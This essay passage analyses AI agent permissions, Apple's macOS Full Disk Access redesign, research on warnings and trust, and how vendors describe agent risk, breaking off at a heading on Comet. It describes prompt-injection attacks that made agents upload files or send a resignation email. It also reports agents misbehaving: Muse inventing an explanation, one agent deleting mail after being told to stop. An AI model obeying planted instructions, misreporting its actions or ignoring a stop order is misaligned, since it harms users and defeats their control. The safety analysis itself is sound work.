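An agent's vendor controls the agent's settings, but on a Mac, Apple designs the screen where users grant access to the disk. In autumn 2026, Apple decided that this screen made it too easy to grant broad access.

The change followed a dispute over Muse, Meta's AI agent. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, wrote in September that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. Heer (2026) explains in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Muse needed both Full Disk Access from macOS and its own Messages Connector feature to read them. Aten maintained that he had declined to connect Messages and later found the connection switched on.

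In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), the developer Manton Reece describes testing part of the story by adding code to his own Mac app that tried to open the Messages database. macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to open the database through Terminal, which did have that permission, macOS displayed a request that Aten could hardly have missed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read messages without permission, though he concedes that what happened is very hard to reconstruct. Muse had added to the confusion by making up an explanation about reading Aten's notifications.

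Reece's test makes it likely that Aten had turned on Full Disk Access at some point. He may not have realized that this gave access to his messages. The test can't show whether Muse then switched on its connector against his wishes. If it did, Meta's default would be at fault, and no change to macOS would fix that.

Apple published its warning on 2 October without naming any company. Heer thinks it was very clearly a response to Aten's story, which the timing supports. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which Apple predicts that the risks of such access "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous. Apple also points out that an app with access to messages can compromise the privacy of the people the user is talking to. It promised that users would in future be able to grant this access only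 "with very explicit user action". Apple gave no date or details, as Pogorelec noted at the time.

Mac developers and writers objected to the idea that Full Disk Access existed for backup apps. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls the idea "nonsense". His own Full Disk Access list included app launchers, a news reader, Apple's image editor Pixelmator Pro and a Madden NFL game, but only a handful of backup programs. He still considers Apple's concern about agents well-founded.

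The developer Michael Tsai explains why the list of apps with Full Disk Access gets so long. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), he writes that all but one of his apps use the permission, often because macOS offers no narrower one that would work. His spam filter needs the user's mail, not their messages or browsing history, but it had to request access to all three. Apps also had no standard way to request the permission or explain why they needed it, so each developer wrote instructions for finding the right page in System Settings. Tsai thinks this made setup harder without making anyone much safer. Users also couldn't see what an app had done with its access.

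These complaints matter when judging users. Someone who had turned on Full Disk Access for a launcher and a spam filter had learned that it was a normal step in setting up a useful app. An agent's request for the same access looked no different, although the agent was much less predictable than those apps.

### The new screen in macOS 27.3

Apple released the new design to testers on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. The details come from Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* and from Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026). To give an ordinary app the permission, a user now goes through these steps:

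1. In Privacy & Security settings, the user clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk.
2. macOS offers two buttons. "Choose Folders" is the default and limits the app to protected folders that the user picks. The other is "Bypass System Protections".
3. A user who clicks "Bypass System Protections" must then click a red OK button for each of three powers. The app will be able to read, change, delete and export all the user's data, view hidden and recently deleted photos, and browse websites as the user.
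4. Only then does the "Turn On Full Disk Access" button work.
5. The user enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings".

The power to browse as the user presumably means access to the browser's login cookies. Few people would have guessed that "Full Disk Access" included this power, and the new screen makes users confirm it separately.

Apple also redesigned the permission that lets one app control others. Hackett reports that the Accessibility permission is now meant specifically for assistive tools such as screen readers, and their developers must apply to Apple for it. Other programs use a new permission called System & App Protection Override. The user chooses which apps a program can control and whether, for each one, it must ask first or may take control at any time. To bypass the protections altogether, the user must give five confirmations, including one for "Monitor Everything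 You Do".

Apple also added a sign in the menu bar that appears when one app is controlling another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that this change drew the most attention from early testers on Reddit, several of whom complained that they couldn't dismiss the sign. One found it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as a program that arranges windows. If the sign is on all day for a harmless window manager, people may learn to ignore it before an agent takes over their mail app. Apple could let users hide it for trusted programs, but then some would hide it for their agents too.

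The wording on the new screen is alarming, and one developer Tsai quotes called the dialog "extremely scary". Apple has deliberately made one choice harder than the other, as manipulative cookie notices do. Apple's version passes the explanation test better, because the company has said openly what it is doing and why, and the three powers are real. Apple also has a commercial interest, since its assistant, Siri, competes with other companies' agents. That is a good reason to watch how Apple treats rival products, but it doesn't make the warnings any less accurate.

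Some early critics were relieved. Gruber had worried that Apple would stop expert users from giving their tools full access, but after seeing the beta he thought it gave people more control. Viticci titled his post *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (2026).

### What testers found missing

In the second beta, an app still couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had given it access to. Tsai considered this the crucial gap. The developer had to write instructions, and the user had to follow them through even more steps than before. If users were unsure which folders to choose, Apple advised them to contact the developer and wait for an answer before granting access. Kevin Grant, another developer Tsai quotes, doubted that users would understand the consequences of each combination and thought an app should present the combination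 it needs.

Apple has since addressed at least part of this. The third beta of macOS 27.3 has Private Folders, which lets an app ask for specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, 2026). The prompts also show how many emails or messages the app could access (Levytam, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*, 2026). This number is much easier to understand than the name of a technical permission, and closer to the warnings that Felt and colleagues recommended after their Android study.

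An agent can now request access to the user's mail directly, without sending the user into System Settings. Fewer people may grant access to the whole disk as a result, but a possible drawback is that more may grant access to their mail, because agreeing has become easy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the people who grant mail access would otherwise have turned on Full Disk Access and how many would have given up.

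Tsai also wanted a read-only option, so that an app could look at data without damaging it. Read-only access would have prevented many of the agent accidents in the Zhong collection, but not the leaks. Tsai worries less about leaks because he blocks most of his apps from using the network. Most people with an agent can't do this, since the language model usually runs on the vendor's servers and the agent has to send it whatever it reads.

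Backup apps are an exception to the new process. Their developers can apply for an entitlement, a special approval from Apple, that keeps the older, simpler screen for new installations. Apple told developers that apps it already knows about will keep the old behaviour for now without the entitlement. The exception makes sense because backup programs need access to many folders. For everything else on Voorhees's list, the user has to work out which folders each app needs or click through every warning. People who click through the warnings for a launcher and a news reader will find them less striking when an agent requests access.

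As of 7 December, macOS 27.3 had not reached the public. MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) describes the version Apple gave developers that day as the final one, unless more bugs turn up. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) had put the public release later in December. So there is no evidence yet about what ordinary users do with the new screen.

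### Whether the new default will hold

Effort is one of the three explanations of default effects, and by number of clicks it favours the narrow choice. Granting broad access takes six clicks and a password once the dialog is open. But to grant narrow access, the user has to know where the agent's files are and which folders it will need later. A novice can grant broad access without knowing any of this, by following a video that shows which buttons to click. Broad access could therefore still be easier for a novice, at least with agents that don't use the new folder requests.

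Apple's default is also only one of two recommendations the user receives. The agent's vendor usually provides a setup guide, and if the vendor tells people there to click "Bypass System Protections" because the agent works best that way, they have to decide whether to believe Apple or the vendor. Many will have chosen the agent because they already like the vendor. Nobody told the participants in Johnson, Bellman and Lohse's experiment to tick the other box, so it offers little guidance on which recommendation users would follow. Vendors could avoid the conflict by asking for access to one folder in their guides.

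People tend to keep what they already have, and this works against Apple's change. Permissions granted before the update stay in force, and the new screen appears only for new requests. Apple had a practical reason to keep the old permissions, since cancelling them all would probably have broken backups and other tools on many Macs without warning. But this means the new screen misses the people whose agents prompted the change. To limit an agent that already has Full Disk Access, its owner must remove it from the list and add it again, and narrowing the access will then feel like taking something away from a program that works. Anyone who opens the Files & Folders settings will see a red stop sign next to the agent's name, but a user who gave an agent access to the whole disk in September and never opens those settings will see nothing new, and the agent will keep that access.

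## What warnings and reassurances do to trust and consent

Apple's new screen slows people down with extra clicks and warns them about the risks. Agent vendors also publish safety messages, which here means any statement they make about risk, whether it warns or reassures. A good message would leave people with calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the agent's reliability. Someone trusts an agent too much if they expect it to make a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks when the real rate is once in 100. A person who does all their filing by hand because they expect a disaster every week from the same agent probably trusts it too little.

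Calibrated trust doesn't settle how much access to grant. Steve Yegge seems to know roughly how often his agents break things, yet he gives them a great deal of access. Users also have to decide how far to trust an agent separately for each kind of work, because an agent that reliably renames files may still be easy to fool with an instruction hidden in an email.

### Trust in the agent and trust in the company

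Users rely on the agent to choose sensible actions and ignore planted text, and on the company to handle their data as promised, admit flaws and repair them. They can be right to trust one and not the other. For example, an honest company can sell an agent that misreads instructions.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Cowork sessions run on the company's servers, which also process any local files that Claude opens. A user who connects a folder must therefore trust both Claude not to damage the files and Anthropic not to misuse their contents.

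People easily merge trust in a vendor with trust in its tool. Even the survey by Salerno and colleagues offered trust in the tool or vendor as a single answer, which more than half of the practitioners chose. A vendor's good reputation is useful evidence about how it will treat data, but weaker evidence about whether instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice can hijack its agent, because even an honest vendor can't guarantee that they won't.

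### Four kinds of safety message

| Kind | Example | What it would have to do to improve a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | "You stay in control" | Be true of the risk the user is about to take |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Make people more careful where mistakes are likely or costly |
| Specific instruction | "Keep financial documents out of this folder" | Describe something the user can recognize and do in time |
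| Published risk figure | "Our reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions" | Come from conditions like the user's own, and allow a comparison |

Warnings need to help users tell dangerous requests from useful ones, not just make them more cautious. Suppose an agent makes ten requests for access, eight useful and two dangerous, and a user would have granted them all. After reading a warning, the user refuses one request in four at random. On average, that blocks two useful requests and half of a dangerous one.

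Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps that studies of AI advice often combine: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. A message can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A permission is harder to check than a chatbot's factual answer because users can't look up what an agent will do later, such as how it will handle a mailbox next month.

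### When feeling in control leads people to disclose more

People can become more willing to take a risk even when the risk hasn't fallen, and the best-known evidence for this comes from privacy research. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments with university students and compares the effect to that of seat belts, which some research suggests lead people to drive more recklessly.

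In the first experiment, students were asked up to 40 questions, any of which they could skip, for a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish their profiles, and told another 65 that it would publish only half the profiles, chosen at random. Answering was safer for the second group, since each student had an even chance that nobody would see the answers. But the second group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

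The gap was larger for intrusive questions than for ordinary ones, and both groups wrote similar amounts about their courses. This counts against the explanation that students made less effort because fewer people might read their profiles. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that the lottery took away the feeling of deciding what became public. That is plausible, but both groups were equally free to skip questions, and some students may have disliked the lottery.

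The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students learned that only other students would see the site, and others that faculty would too. Adding faculty made students clearly less likely to answer intrusive questions when publication depended on the lottery, but had much less effect when publication was certain. Students also reported more concern about privacy when a lottery might show their profiles only to other students than when the site would definitely show them to students and faculty, even though the lottery arrangement was safer.

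In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box before the researchers could publish anything. Students with a single box for the whole survey released about 25 percentage points more of their answers than the group with no boxes, and those with a box beside each question released about 36 points more. In another group, every student ticked all three separate boxes for publishing their gender, age and country of birth, details that would make them much easier to identify.

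The boxes gave students some real control, because they could answer a question and keep the answer private. Releasing more was not necessarily a mistake, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much disclosure is too much. Reduced worry explains only part of the result. After the researchers adjusted for students' stated concern, the 25-point difference fell to 22 and the 36-point difference to 30. The first two experiments are better evidence of misjudgment, because willingness to disclose and the risk of disclosing moved in the same direction.

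Brandimarte and colleagues think people concentrate on whether they release information and neglect what others can do with it afterwards. An agent's folder picker lets a user choose which files to release, but not what the agent does with them or where planted text might lead it to send them. Limiting an agent to one folder does make the user safer, unlike the tick boxes, but users may overestimate how much. Yan's participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three permission designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

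Controls may reassure people better than words do. Brandimarte and colleagues cite earlier research in which privacy assurances made people "clam up", while a survey with an informal feel led them to reveal more. A promise of safety can remind people that there is something to fear, which a row of switches doesn't do. If the same is true of agents, the settings page may do more than the slogan to make people comfortable with broad access.

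### What disclaimers do to reliance on AI

The most familiar AI warning is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. For each of three cases, students chose between two plausible diagnoses, then read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

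This result is weaker evidence that the warning failed than the paper's title implies. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds that a student followed the advice or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Someone about to connect a mailbox to an agent presumably trusts the agent more than these students trusted the advice.

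In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice with a disclaimer or one of two other aids. The aids reduced over-reliance, so people followed less of the bad advice. But they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. Similarly, a user who refuses one permission request in four at random will approve fewer bad requests, but also fewer good ones. In some conditions, participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the model.

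Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research and found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one set of experiments across three kinds of task, they helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. The evidence for these targeted warnings is still limited, but an agent vendor could apply it by replacing "AI can make mistakes" with "Claude may follow instructions hidden in invoices that other people send you".

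All of these experiments measured whether people accepted an answer. None of them varied a vendor's safety message and then measured how much access people gave an agent, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Several come close:

- Wu and colleagues measured permission choices, but they showed every participant the same warning, so nobody can tell what difference it made.
- *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how an agent used personal data and how independently it acted. Participants were less willing to use an agent that ignored their privacy preferences, partly because they felt less in control. The experiment changed the agent's behaviour and left the vendor's statements alone.
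- *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment that exposed participants' own data to a possible leak and asked what they would pay for a label guaranteeing that no leak would occur. That measures what a reliable reassurance is worth to people, but they didn't choose an agent's permissions.

Applying the disclaimer research to permissions is an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. People stop noticing a chatbot's disclaimer because it appears beside every answer, but they have had no time to get used to a warning that appears once, just before they give an agent access to the whole disk. However, a user who ignores that one warning may leave the agent with access for years.

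### Microsoft's warning about agents in Windows 11

In autumn 2025, Microsoft began testing a feature that gives agents their own workspace in Windows 11. The original version of Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* said that people could delegate tasks "while retaining full control" and didn't mention prompt injection.

In November, Microsoft added a much franker passage warning that AI models sometimes produce unexpected outputs and that malicious content in a document could override an agent's instructions, leading to stolen data or installed malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes the company's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". People who switched the feature on also saw a pop-up warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", according to Windows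 Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*.

The advice asks readers to judge their own understanding, and the Android study by Felt and colleagues is a reason to doubt that they can. Anyone who wrongly believes they understand will turn the feature on. The advice also gives careful readers little to do besides leave it off. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes a complaint from the news site Ars Technica that Microsoft hadn't explained how users could keep their devices from being compromised. Microsoft declined to provide details when Ars Technica asked.

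Microsoft's defence is that it didn't rely on the warning alone. Its other measures protect people even if they don't read the warning. The feature was a preview for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished software, and it was off by default. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes separate accounts for agents and a contained workspace that limits what they can see of the user's desktop.

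Only an administrator could turn the feature on, but this turned it on for everyone who used the computer. On a family PC, one person might read the warning and accept the risk for several others who never saw it.

Microsoft's early documentation also implied that turning the feature on gave agents access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. After the news site Windows Latest asked about this, Microsoft clarified that agents would need consent, according to the site's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). Users can now choose whether each agent always has access, must ask every time, or never has access. The choice covers all six folders together, so someone who wants help sorting photos has to give the agent access to their documents as well. That falls short of Microsoft's principle, on the same support page, that an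 agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Microsoft has promised finer controls before general release.

The version of Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) dated 5 December 2025 has a milder warning than an earlier version. It recommends that people read the information and understand the implications, but no longer tells them to enable the feature only if they do understand. The page still promises "full control" a few paragraphs before warning that a malicious document can override the agent's instructions. Users can decide whether an agent may access their folders, but they don't have full control if someone else's document can redirect the agent once it has access.

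### Anthropic's advice to Cowork users

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 for people who wanted an agent like Claude Code without using programmers' tools. Anthropic was open about the risks. In *Cowork*, the newsletter AI Central remarked on the "unusual space" the announcement gave to warnings, including one that Claude could delete local files if instructed to. Anthropic's help page advised users not to give Cowork access to files with sensitive information, such as financial documents, and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

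Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, objected that it isn't fair to ask ordinary users who don't program to watch for suspicious actions. They would have to be paying attention, recognize the action and stop it in time, and each of these is hard. People use an agent so that they can stop watching. Even an alert user couldn't have spotted the problem with the auditor's file that Hossain and colleagues describe. Summer Yue recognized her agent's mistake immediately but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

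The advice about sensitive files is much easier to understand, but it conflicts with how Anthropic promoted the product. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that used hidden instructions to make Cowork upload a user's files. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes the firm's researchers complaining that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize their Desktop. Many people keep tax returns and scanned passports on their Desktop, so to follow the safety advice they would first have to do much of the organizing by hand.

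Anthropic also had technical protections. Willison found that Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Cowork*, a commenter called felixrieseberg told Willison the same thing and added that only folders the user had selected were available inside the machine, though there was much more to do. Willison thought the warnings were honest, because no vendor can guarantee that nobody will find a new attack, but he objected to what Anthropic expected users to do with those warnings.

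Anthropic has since improved the advice. By late 2026, it still told users on its help page to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, but acknowledged that they shouldn't expect to check every command. It suggested looking for files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or a task growing beyond what they had asked for. In its browser guidance, Anthropic tells users to stop if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics or asking for sensitive information.

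This partly answers Willison, since users now have some idea of what to look for. But agents often have good reasons to open files the user never mentioned. An agent searching a mailbox for a missing invoice looks much the same as one following a planted instruction. Anthropic itself notes that Claude could act on such instructions before the user notices.

The most useful advice on the page is what a user can follow before the task starts, such as creating a separate folder for Claude and keeping backups. These steps take a few minutes and still help when the user isn't watching. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts and for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. This is sensible, but it depends on people reading the approval requests.

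The page describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero", which is accurate but almost useless for making a decision, because it is equally true of a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 10 million. Better numbers exist. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against Claude Code's auto mode, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.4%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. That figure could help a user decide, but it applies to a programming tool and to the attacks that one firm thought of, and real attackers keep trying until something works.

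### A company that speaks openly about danger

Anthropic is known for talking about the dangers of AI, including those of its own products. These warnings could help people judge how much access to give its agents, or they could make people trust the company enough to give its agents too much access.

The argument that candour informs users depends on how specific the disclosures are. Anthropic published its reviewing model's 17% miss rate and conceded that auto mode might be a step backwards for careful users, which is information readers can act on. Such admissions also seem to lose companies some business. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, who thinks companies may drop medical disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users.

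However, people may also take a warning as a sign of good character. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. Some took the AI disclaimers as signs of honesty, and one said a disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. This evidence is thin because it comes from a few written comments, and the ratings add little. On average, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.26 when a prominent one appeared at the top. Blanchard and colleagues cite some further support for the underlying idea from consumer research, in which people who thought about a seller's tactics found the seller more credible if the tactics seemed fair.

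A company's sincere warning that future AI could be catastrophic doesn't help users judge whether today's agent will delete their mail. It may even make the product seem very capable and the company unusually careful.

Both arguments can be right about the same person. Suppose a user estimates the risk of a leak this way:

risk = chance that attackers find a weakness × chance that the safeguards miss the attack

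In a hypothetical case, a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a weakness and that its safeguards would miss 50% of attacks, which gives a risk of 5%. A frank warning correctly persuades them that the chance of a weakness is 20%. But it also persuades them that such an honest company must have good safeguards, which would miss only 20% of attacks. Their estimate of the risk falls to 4%, so they grant more access. This is reasonable if the safeguards are that good. If the safeguards still miss half of all attacks, the real risk is 10%, and the user has underestimated it by more than half.

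The dispute is largely about whether vendors' safeguards are good enough to justify the trust they earn by being candid about risks. For example, PromptArmor's researchers said that Anthropic had acknowledged a weakness when it first appeared in Claude Code, but hadn't fixed it by the time they used it against Cowork.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give everyone the same agent, but randomly vary whether participants saw a specific warning and whether the agent came from a company they knew for its candour or one they had never heard of. Participants would choose what to connect, preferably with some of their own data at stake. The researchers should measure low-risk and high-risk access separately, as Ayre, Taba and colleagues did for intentions to ask ChatGPT health questions in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about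 asking ChatGPT*.

If candour informs people, those who saw the outspoken company's warning should still give the agent access to a folder of invoices but become more reluctant to give it access to a whole mailbox. Their estimates of how often the agent fails should also move closer to the tested rate. If candour mainly makes people trust the company, they should grant both kinds of access more readily than people who saw the same warning from the unknown company, and their estimates should be no more accurate.

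So far, there is little reason to expect people to grant fewer permissions when vendors are open about risks in general terms, and even less evidence that they grant more. Vendors' records of what users connected before and after a change of wording would help answer the question, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. Microsoft softened its Windows warning in the same few weeks that it introduced a consent prompt for personal folders, so its records probably couldn't separate the two effects.

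## Marketing that understates risk

A vendor's statements can all be accurate and still leave customers thinking its agent is safer than it is. Most people see the slogan, perhaps a launch video, and then the setup screen. Far fewer open the security documentation. If the vendor explains how the agent can go wrong only in that documentation, most customers will decide how much access to grant without knowing the risks it describes.

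A vendor understates risk when its overall message leaves a reasonable user believing the risk is smaller than the vendor's own evidence shows. A vendor that hasn't discovered a flaw therefore can't understate it in this sense, though it may have been careless not to look. A vendor can also understate a risk without intending to mislead anyone, for example when the person writing its marketing has never read the security documentation.

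### True statements that mislead

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles invoices. In the company's own tests, the agent obeyed hidden instructions in 5 of every 100 documents that contained them.

If the company advertises that its agent never follows hidden instructions, its own test results prove the claim false. Calling the agent the smartest way to do paperwork is praise too vague to prove right or wrong, and few buyers would take it as information about hidden instructions.

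A half-truth is harder to catch than a false claim. For example, a company might truthfully advertise that its agent asks before sending any email, but not mention that the agent can upload files to a website without asking. Buyers will probably conclude, wrongly, that nothing leaves their computer without their approval.

A company might publish its full test results on the ninth page of a security guide linked from the bottom of a settings menu. Researchers and journalists will welcome this warning, but someone about to click Allow will almost certainly not have seen it.

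Whether a marketing claim understates the risk depends on what else the customer is told. A setup screen may correct a salesperson's false claim before the customer grants any access. Vague praise does little harm next to a clear warning, but customers who see only praise may reasonably assume the risk is small.

### A test in five steps

The following test makes the judgement easier to check. Whether a court would call the marketing deceptive is a separate matter.

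1. Quote the claim exactly, with its date and the name of whoever made it.
2. Say what a reasonable user would infer from it. This means an ordinary member of the audience the vendor is addressing, reading with ordinary care.
3. Find what the vendor's own documents said about the risk at that date.
4. Compare the prominence of the claim and the warning. A warning that users meet before they grant access counts for much more than one they could have looked up.
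5. Ask whether the difference would change the decision to grant access. If leaving out a fact would probably change a buyer's decision, the vendor has made a material omission.

Critics can cheat most easily at the second step, by imagining a very gullible user. Asking 50 real customers what they took the claim to mean would be better than guessing. The date in the third step guards against hindsight, since vendors couldn't have advertised what they learned only after launch.

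Companies aren't the only ones promoting agents, so it matters who makes a claim. When an influencer says that an agent will run your life, the claim is the influencer's own, but it becomes part of the company's message if the company pays for it or reprints it.

A product can pass this test and still be dangerous, as long as its vendor is open about the danger.

### Atlas and the warning inside agent mode

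OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 and has since deprecated it. Its agent mode could click through websites for the user, including sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) has a heading that reads "More capability, more control" and tells users that they are "always in control". In context, "always in control" refers to browser memories, the details ChatGPT keeps about sites a person has visited. Users could view, archive or delete these, so the claim was fair. But Maginative's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Browser With Built-In Agent Mode* reports that OpenAI's team repeated the phrase throughout the launch, and a listener could easily have thought it also applied to the agent.

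Further down the same page, OpenAI warned that instructions hidden in a webpage or email could override the agent's intended behaviour. Such an attack could steal data from logged-in sites or cause actions the user didn't intend, and OpenAI conceded that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". It also said the agent couldn't download files, run code in the browser or reach other apps on the computer, and would pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, until the user was watching.

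The fourth step would have been a close call if OpenAI had put the warning only there, below a cheerful example about groceries for a dinner party. But it also put a warning in the product. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes the agent-mode prompt, which told users "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards" and then access their data or act as them on logged-in sites. People could therefore learn the most important thing OpenAI knew while deciding whether to use agent mode. Atlas passes, with a reservation about the repeated phrase "always in control". Anthropic's Cowork also does well on prominence because, as Fortune (2026) reports, the announcement itself warned of prompt injection.

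Two months later, OpenAI went further, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". By then, according to Fortune (2025), several researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the Atlas agent. Readers in October might have thought the weakness was temporary, because OpenAI had promised to patch vulnerabilities as it found them. That would have mattered to anyone who connected an account expecting the danger to pass. OpenAI may well have suspected in October that the problem would last, since The Decoder notes that it dates back at least to GPT-3 and has survived many attempts to fix it. But this is an inference, without a document from October to confirm it. The October warning was still enough for someone deciding whether to try the agent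 that week.

The December article also describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack its own agent. The attacker could test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning about it, and improve the attack before using it. In one successful attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

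In December, OpenAI advised people to avoid requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Its October launch page had shown a shopper asking the agent to get "the usual beach-day stuff". People learn how to use a product from demonstrations, and this one showed the kind of loose request that OpenAI later discouraged. Under the test, this isn't a fault in the October page, because the advice came later, but OpenAI would be at fault if it had kept using the demonstration unchanged after December.

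None of this made Atlas safe. At launch, its main defence seemed to Willison to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times, though OpenAI's head of security published a fuller explanation the next day. The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams and social engineering because people can learn to recognize scams, but only OpenAI can fix its agent. This is a good objection, since a scam has to fool the person who reads it, whereas the user may never see the hidden text that fools an agent. Anyone who took the comparison literally might rely too much on their own vigilance.

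### OpenClaw and the meaning of "your choice"

In January 2026, OpenClaw's creators described it as "the AI that actually does things", according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). By October, "actually" had become "really". The slogan is vague but true, and a reader could even take it as a reason to be careful. Business Today (2026) quotes another tagline, "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." Yue's agent kept deleting her mail after she told it to stop, which is fairly strong evidence against "Your rules."

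In October 2026, OpenClaw's home page had a panel headed "Full System Access", which listed reading and writing files and running shell commands and ended with "Full access or sandboxed—your choice." A newcomer would probably infer that the program asks which one they want, or at least that it doesn't default to full access.

In May, however, OpenClaw's maintainers explained in the documentation that commands on the user's own machine ran without approval prompts by default. They called this "intentional UX" (user experience). In September, they still described sandboxing as opt-in, so the agent runs outside the sandbox unless the user changes the setting.

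OpenClaw's home page had no warning about this or about prompt injection. The closest was a compliment from a user, who wrote that a sandbox on Windows had "prevented deletion of all files on the Desktop". OpenClaw fails the test on this claim because many beginners would probably act differently if the panel read "full access unless you change it". They would know they had something to do before starting.

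The wording on OpenClaw's home page was adequate for programmers, but it could mislead the less technical users who came later. The maintainers have a reasonable defence, which might have succeeded if only programmers had been reading the page. "Full System Access" is a blunt heading, and any programmer knows what a shell can do. The maintainers were also frank in the documentation. In January, in OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), they called running an agent with shell access "spicy" and wrote that no setup is perfectly secure. In May, they advised users to start with the smallest access that works. But by March, people were queuing in Shenzhen to have someone install OpenClaw for them, and one of the testimonials on the home page is from a self-described "total non technical beginner", so the reasonable user in the second step could no longer be assumed to be a programmer.

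The security documentation later became more reassuring. In the October version of OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers wrote that the program "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who keep them are "in good shape". These defaults mostly control who can contact the agent. For example, an unknown person who messages it usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. This protects the owner from strangers' messages, but not from instructions hidden in an email that the owner asks the agent to read. The maintainers explain that danger on a separate, linked page about prompt injection. Even so, "in good shape" looks like a half-truth, and a worse one than the home page's, because people who read a security page are looking for the risks.

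OpenClaw also shows that a vendor can understate risk without having a product to sell. A nonprofit foundation runs the project, and there is no paid version. Pride in the software, or a wish to keep the home page short, may be enough to lead a vendor to understate risk.

Much of the enthusiasm on the home page comes from users. One wrote that OpenClaw is running their company, and another that it will probably run their life. The foundation didn't write these posts, but it made them part of its message by choosing to display them. One testimonial describes an agent that misread its owner's reply and started a fight with an insurance company. The owner was pleased because the insurer reopened the claim. Someone else might have called that a dangerous mistake, but readers of the home page see it only as a success.

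### Comet and the missing evidence

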